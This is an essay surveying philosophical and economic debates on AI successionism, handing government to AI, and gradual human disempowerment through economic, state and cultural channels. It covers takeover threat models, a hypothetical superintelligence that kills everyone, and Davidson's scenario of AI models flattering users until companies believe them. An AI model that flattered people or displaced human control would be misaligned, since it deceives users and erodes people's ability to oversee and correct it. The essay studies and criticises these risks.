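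Alexander's explanation is easier to defend than Williams's, because it would also protect the aliens if humans attacked them. Members of any group can ask which side someone is on, and they have often used the question to silence people who objected to cruelty. But a right not to be killed protects less than Williams wanted to protect. If the aliens offered everyone a long and pleasant life on condition that nobody had children, and everyone freely agreed, no one's rights would be violated, but humans would eventually die out. Many people would still think something terrible had happened.

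Panickssery agrees that it would be hard to justify a definition of value that required "biological meat-humans". She objects to successionism because she prefers her own kind, as she prefers her own family. She wouldn't have her relatives killed or sterilised so that smarter, kinder and happier people could replace them, and she doesn't think she has to show that her relatives are better than the replacements.

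The comparison with a family has some support from philosophy. Thomas Douglas notes that most philosophers who write about partiality think parents are justified in favouring their own children. He adds that parents can be partial towards children who don't exist yet, for example by saving money for them. If that is reasonable, people who want humanity to have descendants may reasonably give that wish some priority.

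One reader of Panickssery's essay objected that biology had also given him a desire to hurt those who oppose him, and that he works hard to suppress it. He is right that having an instinct doesn't justify acting on it. But people who think carefully about their instincts reject some and keep others, and they usually keep their love for their family because it needn't harm anyone else. The reader's better objection was that a preference for humans could do harm if it left no room in the world for conscious machines.

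Panickssery would accept very gradual change to humanity, so long as each generation came from the last and endorsed the next. Chimpanzee-like ancestors turned into humans in roughly this way. She contrasts this with a story in which chimps raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimps and take over the planet. Successionists might ask why descent should matter if the llamas really were better. Panickssery thinks it matters in the same way that it matters to a mother that the hospital sends her home with her own baby rather than a healthier one.

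People can also value humanity without relying on kinship. In *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, Andreas Mogensen describes a view he finds in work by G. A. Cohen and Johann Frick, that people have reason to conserve valuable things that already exist, including humanity. For example, a town may keep its medieval church even if an architect could put a finer building on the site. Not everyone is certain that humanity deserves this. Mogensen points out that the moral philosopher Derek Parfit leaned only cautiously towards the view that the good in all of history will outweigh the suffering. But someone unsure about that balance could still want to conserve what is good.

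### From "they matter" to "we should give way"

Moral standing doesn't entitle anyone to rule, though successionists often move quickly from the claim that other minds matter to the claim that humans should give up control. The daughter's neighbours have full moral standing, and some of them are wiser than she is, but she doesn't owe them her house. The argument for giving up control needs at least three further premises: that the successors would have moral standing, that their values would be good, and that they and humans couldn't share the future.

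It is uncertain whether AI systems would have moral standing. Alexander hopes that anything intelligent enough to outcompete humans would also be conscious, but he fears that consciousness might accompany only a small fraction of the ways to process information. He also worries that millions of copies of one AI model might be more like a hive mind than a nation of individuals.

In *The Moral Circle* (2025), Sebo argues that people should give some moral consideration to any being that has a realistic chance of mattering, even if the chance is low. This is a sensible rule for deciding how to treat AI systems. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a machine can suffer, it would be wrong to torment it for fun. But the same uncertainty is a reason not to replace people with machines, because people certainly matter and the machines might feel nothing. Even someone who cared only about the total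 amount of consciousness in the universe would want very good evidence before making that exchange.

Conscious successors could also have terrible values, as conscious humans sometimes do. Alexander contrasts two stories. In one, machines with recognisable hopes settle the galaxy, make art that humans can't follow, argue about politics and remember their human ancestors fondly. In the other, an unconscious machine kills everyone and turns the galaxy into paperclips. He expects something in between. He could accept a future close to the first story, but he doesn't expect that kind of AI to appear by default.

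In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone if companies built it with anything like current methods. In an online supplement, *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, they reply that they do care about the welfare of minds in general, including minds with nothing like a human body or human values, and that they want humanity to build superintelligence one day. They oppose handing the future to the first superintelligence people manage to build because they expect it to be bad for nearly every kind of mind.

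Soares illustrates this with a parable. Some engineers reassure themselves that an AI's goals will at least be complex. The AI then burns as fuel every human and every alien child it can reach, and fills galaxies with elaborate puppet shows in which no two speeches are alike. Nobody is there to watch, since the AI itself never had any feelings. The universe still contains complexity and intelligence, but nothing that makes them worth having.

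Yudkowsky and Soares call their moral view cosmopolitan, meaning that they welcome value systems very different from their own. They see no contradiction in refusing to hand power to most possible superintelligences, because most possible minds are not cosmopolitan. A mind that wanted all the resources for its own purposes would prevent other civilisations from existing, so people who value variety have a reason not to give it control.

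Much of this depends on their prediction, which many AI researchers reject as far too confident. If a superintelligence turned out to be conscious, kind and interested in other minds, most of their case against handing it control would disappear. They would still object to its killing people, which they call a "grotesque tragedy in its own right". Even so, they have shown that a person can oppose a handover without being a speciesist, so Page's accusation doesn't fit them, though it may fit someone who would reject every possible successor.

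### Whether minds could share the future

Yudkowsky and Soares think it is a mistake to choose between racing to build superintelligence and keeping everything human for ever. They think humanity could take its time and aim for a future in which humans or their descendants live alongside new kinds of mind. A reader of Panickssery's essay proposed giving people with ordinary hopes for their families everything within a billion light years, and giving people with grander ambitions the rest. Another reader observed that more space can't settle some disagreements. For example, someone who thinks animal suffering is monstrous will still object to it in another galaxy.

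Torres (2026), a philosopher who campaigns against what they call the pro-extinctionism of Silicon Valley, distinguishes a replacement view from a coexistence view in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*. Supporters of coexistence want to create superior "posthuman" beings and keep ordinary humans as well. Torres considers this hopelessly unrealistic, because humans would be useless to the posthumans and would use up resources that the posthumans could put to other purposes.

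Torres assumes that the posthumans would keep only what was useful to them. People look after frail parents and protect remote islands for the sake of seabirds, so powerful beings don't always behave that way. Still, humans have driven many species to extinction without disliking them. Torres may be too confident, but anyone who hopes to share the future ought to explain what would protect the weaker party.

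Even if Torres is right, it wouldn't follow that humans should give way, because nobody has to create the posthumans. If a couple knew that a lodger would eventually throw them out of their home, the natural conclusion would be that they shouldn't take one. Torres draws this conclusion about posthumans and opposes the whole project. A successionist who says that sharing is impossible has therefore given a strong argument against building the successor.

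The position would be different if the new minds already existed, had moral standing and good values, and there were room for only one side. People might then owe them a great deal. But beings with good values would presumably hesitate before killing or displacing anyone. Alexander says that aliens who wanted to wipe out humanity would not be as superior as they thought, and that he would be most willing to accept a successor that didn't want to replace people by force.

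### Partiality without dominance

A preference for humans doesn't justify ruling other minds. Partiality permits people to do more for those close to them, within limits set by what they owe to others. A mother may feed her own child before a neighbour's, but she may not steal the neighbour's food to give her child a second pudding, and she certainly may not keep the neighbour's child as a servant.

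Humans cross those limits with animals all the time. Panickssery's argument would allow a person to save her brother from a fire before saving a pig, but not to keep the pig in a crate for its whole life so that her brother could have slightly cheaper bacon. People who defend crates have to claim that the pig's suffering hardly counts, and a preference for one's own family doesn't show that.

Sebo calls the belief that human interests always take priority "human exceptionalism". He allows that an average human may have more at stake than an average animal, and that humans have special bonds with one another. But humans affect enormous numbers of animals, and may one day affect enormous numbers of AI systems. If each of these beings matters even a little, their combined interests could outweigh human interests in some decisions. He also accepts that people must look after themselves to do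 any good for others, so he doesn't expect them to hand over everything at once.

Sebo faces a version of the utility monster problem, with a huge number of small claims in place of one enormous appetite. A limit on what anyone must sacrifice would help him as much as it helps humans. But most of what he asks for is far less than extinction. A farmer who stops using crates loses some profit, and a company that prevents needless distress in an AI system, if the system can feel any, may lose almost nothing.

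Someone could accept all this and still want humans to stay in charge of AI for safety's sake. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, reports that the computer scientist Boaz Barak wants people to monitor AI systems closely enough to keep control of them. This argument doesn't require humans to be superior or AI to lack moral standing. A hospital may isolate a patient with a dangerous infection although she has done nothing wrong and matters as much as anyone. But it has to treat her well and let her out when the danger is over. If AI systems have moral standing, people who control them for safety owe them something similar.

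Permanent control is harder to justify, because it would continue even if the danger had passed. Yudkowsky and Soares, who take the danger seriously, say that a civilisation locked for ever into the values of present-day humans sounds "outright dystopian". They ask readers to imagine that people had frozen morality thousands of years ago.

### Vallor's new humanism

Humanists have often defended humanity by listing the traits that make humans unique, but animals and then machines turned out to do more of the things on the list. Shannon Vallor calls this kind of humanism naive. In Vox's *How to fall in love with humanity again* (2026), she admits that humanists have wrongly imagined that other living things lack feelings, intelligence or moral standing. She thinks this history makes it tempting to go further and treat any attachment to humanity as the same mistake.

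Vallor regards this contempt for humanity as a symptom of social problems. She says people are lonelier, more tired and less certain about the future, and have lost institutions and local networks of care that gave them reasons to trust one another. Instead of repairing these, she argues, some people present their loss of faith as enlightenment. Her explanation is at least as plausible as the one that says successionists want to feel like heroes, but neither shows that successionists' arguments are wrong.

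Vallor's own proposal is more useful against that argument. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she borrows the Spanish philosopher José Ortega y Gasset's idea that humans have no fixed nature and must continually make themselves. She calls this "autofabrication". On this view, people stand to lose the freedom to decide together what to become, and no machine can take that away just by scoring higher on a test. In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, she complains that talk of "superhuman" AI erases what is most important about being human.

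This version of humanism can also accommodate change. Samuel finds Pope Leo's call in *Magnifica Humanitas* to "remain profoundly human" insufficient, because humans have been altering themselves since farming changed their diet and reshaped their jaws. A humanist of Vallor's kind can welcome some new technologies and refuse others, but she still needs a way to decide which. Panickssery's test, that people should be able to reflect on each step and endorse it, is a reasonable start. It would rule out a sudden replacement that nobody had agreed to, but it doesn't resolve cases where half of a society endorses a change and the other half is horrified by it.

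Some people hope to avoid the choice by merging with AI. Alexander doubts this would work for long. For about ten years after the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat a program alone, but now the human adds nothing. Torres objects that the merged beings might then replace everyone who had stayed human. Vallor's humanism gives a reason to care about those people, who would no longer have a part in deciding what humanity becomes.

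### Handing over control for people's own good

Vallor's emphasis on deciding together conflicts with handoverism, even though handoverists put human interests first. In *Against Against Handover*, Alexander compares the state to a service provider. He argues that people will be glad to have robot rubbish collectors if they are safer and cleaner than human ones, and sees no reason to treat legislators differently if robots can keep order and coordinate people better. He thinks those who object are treating government as a matter of national pride and want one of their own in charge.

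He also makes the more worrying argument that AI could help a tyrant take over a democracy. Would-be tyrants now have to rely on workers and soldiers, who can refuse to cooperate. If AI replaced both, whoever commanded the machines could seize power and never lose it. A trustworthy AI that no single person commanded might then be safer than any human ruler.

Alexander's argument about tyrants is much better than his comparison with rubbish collection. Residents don't mind who empties their bins, but a councillor who wants to keep the branch library open cares very much whether residents have a say, for reasons that have nothing to do with wanting a human in charge. If Tasioulas is right that taking part in decisions is itself a large part of living well, a ruler that made every decision for people would fail to serve their interests, however well the decisions turned out.

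A handoverist can reply that a good AI ruler would know this and leave many decisions to people, and perhaps it would. But Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent enough to rule, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play. Both questions are urgent if the handover is permanent, because people couldn't remove the AI if they had misjudged it.

Few people in the industry openly defend such an arrangement. *Being Against Handoverism* reports that Jan Leike, a prominent alignment researcher, disavows it. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know people don't want a handover but have no better plan. He knows of only one alternative he considers less bad, which is not to build superintelligence. Dean Ball, a policy writer who now works at OpenAI, says in *The Silent Consensus* that many people in technology expect human primacy to end, though they mostly say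 so quietly or not at all.

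## How people could lose influence without a hostile AI

Few people want to hand control to AI, but a society could do so gradually without anybody choosing it. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that ordinary competition could take influence away from people even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. Each firm, government or household would give AI a little more to do because it was cheaper or better at the job. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) describes the result as a build-up of local decisions to delegate, many of them rational, which together could leave humanity unable to set and reset its own goals.

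Economies, states and cultures now give people much of what they want. Kulveit and colleagues attribute this partly to deliberate control, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and partly to institutions' need for people to work, pay taxes, fight and pay attention. This need is easy to overlook because it has always been there, but it means institutions can't neglect people too badly and still function. A mill owner who starved his workers would have nobody to run the mill, but if AI ran it, he would lose nothing by neglecting the people who lived nearby.

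Institutions also reward some things that are bad for people, such as selling addictive apps. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

### The economy

Most people have influence in the economy because someone pays them to work. Firms compete to make what workers want to buy with their wages, and workers can threaten to leave a bad employer.

Suppose a haulage firm replaces its dispatchers with AI agents and halves its prices. Its rivals must copy it or close, even if their owners would rather keep their dispatchers. As this happens in one industry after another, workers receive a smaller share of all income, and firms produce more for whoever receives the rest, perhaps AI developers who want chips and power stations. Firms then replace their managers too. If agents make better decisions about hiring, buying and investing, a firm that waits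 for a human to approve each one will lose business to firms that don't wait.

People could lose influence even without mass unemployment. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that some people may be willing to work for any wage, and that a shortage of robots might help manual workers for a while, since their work may take longer to automate than mental work. It still considers it highly plausible that workers would become poorer relative to the owners of capital and AI. Earning power is spread fairly widely because each person has only one brain, but one person can own any number of data centres.

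### The state

Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. The following example, with invented figures, illustrates how the first of these needs could fade.

A hypothetical state collects 100 billion a year, half of it from taxes on wages. It could save 2 billion by closing clinics and technical colleges, but workers would become sicker and less skilled and earn a tenth less. Wage taxes would fall by 5 billion, leaving the state 3 billion worse off. Decades later, AI firms pay most of the taxes, and wage taxes supply only 5 billion of the 100 billion. The same closures still save 2 billion but now reduce wage taxes by only 0.5 billion, so the state gains 1.5 billion. A month-long general strike now costs the state about 0.4 billion in wage taxes, down from about 4 billion.

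The minister may still keep the clinics open, because she is decent or because patients vote, but she no longer has a financial reason to. She has a new reason to listen to the AI firms, because the state could hardly survive if they moved abroad.

The example assumes that total revenue stays the same. If AI made the country so rich that revenue rose to 1,000 billion, a twentieth would again be 50 billion, and closing the clinics would lose money as it did before. But the lost taxes would be only half of one per cent of revenue, so a busy minister might not notice. It would therefore be easier for the government to ignore the people who use the clinics, even though it could more easily afford to treat them.

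Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to countries that live on oil. *Position* (2026), which argues for taxing AI models by the amount of text they process, makes the same comparison and says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. This is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where oil pays for extensive public services. In *From Rents to Welfare* (2023), the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog concluded that rulers of oil states spend generously on welfare when they fear that a subversive movement might overthrow them. Rulers who don't need their people's taxes may therefore still look after them if they fear being overthrown.

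AI could remove that reason too, since automated forces would not refuse orders as soldiers sometimes do, and surveillance could identify protest organisers before a crowd gathers. Gomes (2026) models a government that invests in digital surveillance to stay in power. In the model, a deeply autocratic regime can coexist with rapid progress in AI if the surveillance works well. If it works badly, harsher rule goes with declining technology, output and welfare.

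*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, argues that people in a democracy will still have the power to vote, choose representatives and regulate AI. Pensioners show that this power is real, since politicians court them even though they pay little tax on wages. But a vote matters only if officials carry out the result, and officials who ignored one have always had to fear that the public would stop working, paying taxes and obeying.

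Elections could also come to matter less even if everyone respects the results. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to draft them and even what the existing law is. Officials might come to see human decisions as a source of delay or a security risk. Elections already matter less in the town where councillors approve whatever the AI agents draft, although the town still holds them.

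### Culture and everyday life

Ideas have always depended on people to spread them. The Shakers, a Christian sect that required celibacy, have dwindled to a handful of members, partly because they had no children to bring up in the faith. Customs that badly harm the people who follow them also tend to die out or become less common. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this check on harmful ideas would weaken if AI systems wrote most of the stories, songs and arguments, and passed them on to one another. An ideology could then keep spreading even if it harmed its human followers.

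In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, the AI researcher Tom Davidson accepts that the old check on harmful culture would weaken, but thinks another would remain. He argues that if people had most of the money, they would still decide which films and ideas did well. Those who fell for harmful ones would visibly suffer and lose status, and others would copy people who were flourishing.

Kulveit replied that this treats people's tastes as fixed, when culture largely forms them. He gave the example of anonymous X accounts, run by people in India and Pakistan with very little money, that influence what Elon Musk thinks, although he is more than ten million times richer than they are. Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produced the culture. But people also own the companies that produce clickbait, and those owners want whatever earns the most. Another participant was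 more hopeful, suggesting that if groups that favoured human interests paid for only 1% of AI-made content, they might still make it about as engaging as the rest, and people might then prefer it.

Everyday social life also depends on people needing each other. Suppose a man practises the drums in the evenings and the woman next door goes to bed early. Today she has to knock on his door, and he has some reason to be considerate because he may want her to take in a parcel or feed his cat. If they both had AI agents, the agents could agree within seconds on quiet after eight and a small payment, sparing the neighbours an awkward conversation. Another agent could handle the parcel and the cat. The neighbours would get a fair bargain, but they would no longer have a practical reason to be on good terms.

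The agents would also have to decide what counts as fair. If one company supplied the agents for a whole city, its settings would determine how thousands of quarrels ended. Neighbours would no longer work out together how much noise people should put up with, and would lose a small piece of collective agency that no law had given them. AI companions could make people need one another even less, by offering company they would otherwise have had to seek from each other.

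### How one loss speeds the others

People who lose influence in one of these areas usually try to make up for it in another. Workers with no bargaining power ask the state for protection, and citizens with a bad government strike, protest or take their money elsewhere. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI would weaken people's influence in all the areas at once, leaving them less able to use one to make up for losses in another.

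The dispatchers who lost their jobs, for example, now need an income from the state. But the state has lost the taxes they paid, so it has less reason to support them. The haulage firm can spend its profits on lobbying and on AI-made campaigns that present human dispatchers as slow and unsafe. Once most voters agree, politicians can relax the rules that require a human in charge, and firms can replace more people.

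Davidson asked why the three areas, which start out serving people reasonably well, wouldn't keep one another that way. Rich and well-informed citizens could vote for good laws, and good laws could keep citizens rich and well informed. The question is fair, because feedback amplifies change in either direction. The argument therefore needs something that pushes all three areas the wrong way, and competition is the only serious candidate. Competition is strong among hauliers, but Davidson doubts that it is as strong among a few governments and AI companies that could agree to restrain themselves.

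### Shares and taxes

Davidson's main economic objection is that people would own the machines. Wages might disappear, but the human owners would then receive the income from capital, and AI systems could invest it for them as well as anyone. If AI systems earned wages of their own, competition from new copies might drive those wages down to what it costs to run the computers. If it didn't, governments could tax the wages at more than 50% and give people the proceeds. A reader of the *Gradual Disempowerment* post added that companies largely serve their shareholders' interests even though shareholders seldom understand what the companies do.

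Kulveit and colleagues cite an essay by Beren Millidge, *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, against this kind of reassurance. In the exchange with Davidson, Kulveit used it to argue that a fund that tracks the whole economy is hard to build while the economy is changing radically. A co-author added that, at the time, most people in the United States and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. Davidson's supporters replied that such legal limits would restrict AI investors at least as much as human ones, so they would concentrate wealth among a few people without moving any to machines.

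Ownership also depends on the state to enforce it. Davidson said this dependence was nothing new, but the co-author pointed out that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a living, while a pensioner who loses her pension may go hungry. In an economy without wages, everyone would be as vulnerable as the pensioner.

Some proposals would give everyone a share of the economy before that happened. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* (2026) cites one called Universal Basic Capital, under which every citizen would receive a stake. Davidson suggests that the state could require people to invest such a stake and spend only the returns, so that it wouldn't need to redistribute again each year. The returns would be a more reliable income than an annual grant, but the stake would give people less influence than a job does, because someone with a tiny holding in every company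 can't usefully threaten to withdraw it.

Taxes raise similar difficulties. Kulveit and colleagues propose taxing AI, but only as a stopgap, because people who live on redistributed money depend on whoever redistributes it. *Economic Governance of Autonomous Agents and Robots* adds that companies avoid ordinary profit taxes by moving profits and intellectual property abroad. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) finds that a country such as the United Kingdom could avoid part of this problem by taxing AI companies' revenue from domestic customers, because the tax would apply wherever the companies' computers were. Such a tax may therefore be workable, but *Position* argues that governments must pass it early, while they still have a reason to care about the people it would support.

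### Advisers who tell the truth

Davidson thinks aligned AI systems, which do what the people they work for want, would give rulers plenty of warning. The leaders of a few countries and companies could ask truthful, superintelligent advisers whether they were about to lose control, and could agree among themselves to stop. He doesn't see how they could then end up powerless. Like the handoverists, he also thinks it might be a grave mistake to keep aligned AI out of government.

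Kulveit replied by asking whom the advisers would serve. If a government's AI systems served the president personally, the country would be a dictatorship. If they served the government as an institution, they would pursue its interests, and the people nominally in charge would approve whatever came to them. Kulveit compared those people to the British monarch. Tax authorities have collected revenue in the monarch's name since about the thirteenth century, but the King no longer has much say in how the government spends it.

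One reader of the exchange objected that British kings had not lost their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up their remaining power partly because they remembered this. The comparison shows that a title can outlast the power that once went with it, but it is poor evidence that people can lose power without a fight.

Even well-informed leaders might choose badly. Another co-author imagined rulers who accept great wealth and power for the next hundred years in return for letting their AI do as it pleases afterwards. Each ruler who accepted would put pressure on the others to do the same, because anyone who refused might be too weak to matter by the time the hundred years were over. Leaders who wanted to cooperate would also have to agree on how to divide the benefits, and there may be no obviously right way to do that.

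Davidson tried to make the best case for the theory himself. In his version, customers prefer AI models that flatter them, companies stop selling truthful ones because those make the companies look bad, and eventually the companies' own staff believe the flattery. He found this more convincing than he had expected, but still guessed that a world where developers solve alignment and all humans lose power anyway is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. He called his notes very rough. Zvi Mowshowitz is far more pessimistic in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. He expects gradual disempowerment by default even if AI faithfully serves its users and developers, and thinks people would be unlikely to survive it for long.

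This disagreement matters much less for most people's agency than the two sides suggest. Davidson finds the theory far more convincing as an account of how a small elite could end up with all the power. The councillor would have no more say over her library under a dozen company owners than under a machine. His objection is a good answer to the claim that all of humanity would lose control, but it doesn't show that most people would keep their agency.

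Kulveit and colleagues suggest that people could have AI delegates, which would argue for their interests fast enough to keep up with other AI systems. The councillor's delegate might find that the town's agents had undervalued the library and make the case for it overnight. This would help her only if the town had to give her wishes some weight, and if she still understood enough to tell whether the delegate was representing her well. The enfeeblement Russell warned of would make this harder to judge.

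### Whether people would put up with it

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, complains that people hardly do anything in such scenarios. Jedlička says that Kulveit and colleagues describe many processes that make the danger worse and none that hold it back. In their extreme case, people resemble "cattle in an industrial farm". In reality, people form unions, strike, vote for angry parties and break machines. US screenwriters have already used collective bargaining to demand limits on AI. Jedlička expects professionals who lose their jobs to organise better than earlier displaced workers did, because they are highly skilled.

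He also expects countries to diverge. The European Union, with its strong tradition of regulation and workers' rights, may cope with the shock better than the United States, while the Chinese Communist Party can control both the technology and what people say about it. People within one country might also split between those whose livelihoods depend on AI companies and those the companies have displaced. Some people may grow attached to an AI companion and defend it, while others may resist because they resent AI's intrusion into close relationships.

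This is a serious gap in the theory, and Jedlička is right that it makes a smooth, worldwide slide less likely. But he grants that revolts like that of the Luddites, the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, often had little lasting direct effect. The theory also predicts that strikes will lose their force as employers stop needing the strikers. If that is correct, resistance has its best chance early, while employers and governments still need people. A country that held back would also have to live beside others that didn't, so its choice would last only if it could tolerate falling behind or persuade them to hold back too.

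### Tools instead of agents

In *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026) propose that societies favour AI tools over AI agents. They work on post-growth economics, which holds that rich countries should stop treating economic growth as a goal. Their proposal draws on the social critic Ivan Illich, who distinguished tools that people control and that increase their autonomy from tools that make people dependent. They put specialised systems that help someone solve a problem in the first group, and systems that make decisions on people's behalf in the second.

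One of their examples is AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins and leaves biologists to decide what to do with them. They also endorse a proposal by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others for a "scientist AI", which would explain the world without acting in it. In the town, a tool could show the councillor what the library would cost under different assumptions and let her challenge the result. She would have to understand the trade-offs herself, and the council would still have to decide.

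The proposal would do more for the councillor than for the dispatchers. If a tool lets one dispatcher do the work of twenty, nineteen people lose their wages and the state loses the tax on those wages, even though a human is still in charge of every lorry. Tools may also become agents in practice if people accept every suggestion without reading it. And firms that used agents would undercut firms that didn't, so the preference for tools would have to bind everyone.

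O'Neill and colleagues recognise that competition is part of the problem. They would turn the leading AI laboratories into collectively owned not-for-profits, and they see a strong case for national or international development of AI, perhaps in an institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. These changes are much larger than a preference for tools, which may not last without them.

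They also want people to base their identity on something other than paid work. Using estimates from 2013, they find that the occupations most exposed to automation tended to be those that people found less satisfying and meaningful. With 2023 estimates for the same 417 occupations, the pattern weakens or reverses, and the exposed occupations include teachers, therapists and senior executives. Exposed jobs won't necessarily disappear, but fewer people can now assume that automation will affect only work that people dislike.

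Retired people, who turn to community, care, learning, nature and civic life, are one model for life without work. They are encouraging evidence that people can live well without a job. But most of them had decades in which others needed their work, and younger workers now support them. The example is also more relevant to meaning than to influence. People who were happy to give up their jobs would lose their bargaining power just as surely as people forced out, and perhaps sooner, because they wouldn't resist.

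For this reason, the job guarantee that O'Neill and colleagues favour is more promising than their advice about identity. They worry that a universal basic income would leave a "meaning vacuum", and they propose spending the gains from AI on jobs in areas such as mental health support, education and environmental restoration. If the work really needed doing, it would give people more than the factory supervisors in Banks's Culture have. But the state would pay everyone's wages, so the plan would require a state that still answered to its citizens.

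### Measuring the loss

For people to lose influence in this way, AI would have to replace them in nearly everything that institutions need from them, competition would have to put those who held back at a disadvantage, and people would have to fail to secure other forms of power in time. The argument gives no rate for this loss of influence, and nobody has measured one.

In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say that no widely accepted measures exist and propose some based on social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can secure an outcome by agreeing on it, whatever everyone else wants. A decisive coalition is minimal if the loss of any one member would end that power. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions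 are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

In a council of nine that decides by majority, any five councillors form a minimal decisive coalition. There are 126 such groups, all entirely human. The report identifies three ways in which AI could change this:

- Fewer people take part. If the town cuts its council to three, any two of them can decide everything.
- AI systems gain a formal say. If every decision also needs the planning agent's approval, there are still 126 minimal coalitions, but the agent belongs to all of them and people can no longer decide anything alone.
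- AI systems control the agenda. The nine councillors vote as before, but the agent chooses which plans they see.

At the end of the process, a single minimal coalition decides everything. Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in areas such as government, the armed forces and critical infrastructure. They also want organisations to test whether they could restore human decision-making, which means keeping people who still know how to make those decisions.

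Counting coalitions could miss the councillor's problem. She and her colleagues still have all their formal powers, but they never use them against the agents. To detect that, someone would have to record how often a decision changes because a person objected. Moon and Boudreaux do want evaluations to cover AI's influence on outcomes as well as its formal role.

Economic models have a similar gap. The results of *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* depend most on how quickly displaced workers become jobless. That rate is also the model's least well-supported input, so the model produces a range rather than a forecast. Uncertainty about speed matters for Davidson's argument that people can safely put off dealing with gradual disempowerment until they understand it better and have more capable AI to help them. Waiting would be sensible if disempowerment took eighty years, but if it took eight,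 a town might discover the problem only after the last people who knew how to plan its bus service had retired.

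## Past cases of groups and experts who lost first place

People have lost first place before, both to other people and to machines. Aristocrats lost their hold on government, champions lost to computer programs, and one Austrian village lost nearly all its work. These losses were much narrower than the one critics of AI fear, but they show how people behaved afterwards.

### Barnett's aristocrats

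Matthew Barnett argues that gradual disempowerment could be good if it happened peacefully. His precedent is the landed aristocracy, which lost much of its relative power during the Industrial Revolution. Few people now regret this. Industry made societies so much richer that an aristocrat could own a smaller share of the wealth and still live as well as before. Aristocrats were also not the only people who mattered, and Barnett thinks industry left most other people better off.

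He thinks the same could be true of AI. If people kept their property and traded peacefully with AI systems, they might grow richer while their share of the world's wealth shrank, as pensioners now live on savings without working. If the AI systems had moral standing, their gains would count too. A longer version of the argument, in the comments on Beren Millidge's *Capital ownership will not prevent human disempowerment*, includes the point that aristocrats were individuals with their own interests, and that some made fortunes as industrialists.

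Millidge expects people to lose control of the economy, but he agrees with Barnett about living standards. He thinks it is probably better to be a minor rich person with a country house today than a powerful lord several hundred years ago, which modern medicine alone makes plausible.

Other readers of the essay disputed the history. One pointed out that the heirs of European nobles are still very rich on average. Another replied that this counts only the families that survived, and asked what happened to the French royals and the Qing dynasty. Barnett can set revolutions aside because he defends only peaceful disempowerment, but his argument then depends heavily on the transition being peaceful, and aristocrats didn't always lose power peacefully. British peers lost their veto over most legislation through an Act of Parliament in 1911, while Russian nobles lost their estates, and in many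 cases their lives, after the revolution of 1917.

The gains to everyone else could also be slow to arrive. *If AI is normal technology, history is not reassuring* argues that people who look only at the long-run benefits of the agricultural and industrial revolutions miss immense harms that can last for generations.

### What the aristocrats kept

Where aristocrats lost their dominance peacefully, many kept their land and houses. In Britain, most hereditary peers kept their seats in the House of Lords until 1999. A younger son with no land could also do useful work as an army officer, a barrister or a company director, because no machine did those jobs better.

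The industrialists who overtook the aristocracy had much the same needs. In 1895 the Duke of Marlborough married Consuelo Vanderbilt, an heiress to an American railway fortune, and her family's money helped restore his palace. Industrialists owned factories, so they also wanted courts that protected property, and those courts protected the duke's land too. AI systems might not share such interests with people.

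Barnett answers this kind of worry by pointing out that the rest of society could already easily overpower any one person. People don't live in fear of this because the law protects them. This is true, but the judges and police officers who enforce the law also need its protection. One of Barnett's critics asked whether chimpanzees could have set up a legal system that kept humans out of their habitat.

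Aristocrats lost first place even though they had owned most of the wealth. Millidge explains that they owned land, while most of the new wealth came from factories, canals and railways, which other people built. If existing owners capture half the wealth in each new round of growth, and each round is much larger than the one before, the original owners' heirs would hold a quarter of the economy after two rounds and about 3% after five, though they might still be very comfortable. Millidge thinks one half is probably too high.

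A comfortable duke who no longer runs the country has lost his dominance but hardly any of his agency. He can start a business or campaign for a cause, and his efforts make as much difference as anyone else's. His case supports the view that people can live well without being on top. It is little reassurance about the councillor, whose vote would change nothing however rich she became. Barnett's point about the winners is also weaker for AI, because the commoners who gained from industry had moral standing and AI systems may not.

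### Chess and Go after the machines won

*Is AI Making Mastery Obsolete?*, an article about beaten champions, asks whether there is any reason to go on playing games that AI has mastered. Chess players have faced this question since 1997, when Deep Blue beat Kasparov. A program on an ordinary phone can now beat any grandmaster, yet people still play in clubs, in schools and in huge numbers online, and professionals still compete for the world title. It is hard to tell how machines affected the number of players, because websites count accounts rather than people, and because lockdowns and the television series *The Queen's Gambit* brought in many beginners in 2020.

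Players managed this partly by keeping machines out of their competitions. A grandmaster may study with a program at home, but organisers will disqualify her if she consults it during a game. This ban resembles Yudkowsky's proposal to keep superintelligences off people's "local playing field", and a tournament arbiter is enough to enforce it. It also does little harm, because nobody else depends on the result of a chess game. But if a hospital banned an excellent diagnostic program so that its doctors could go on making diagnoses, patients might die.

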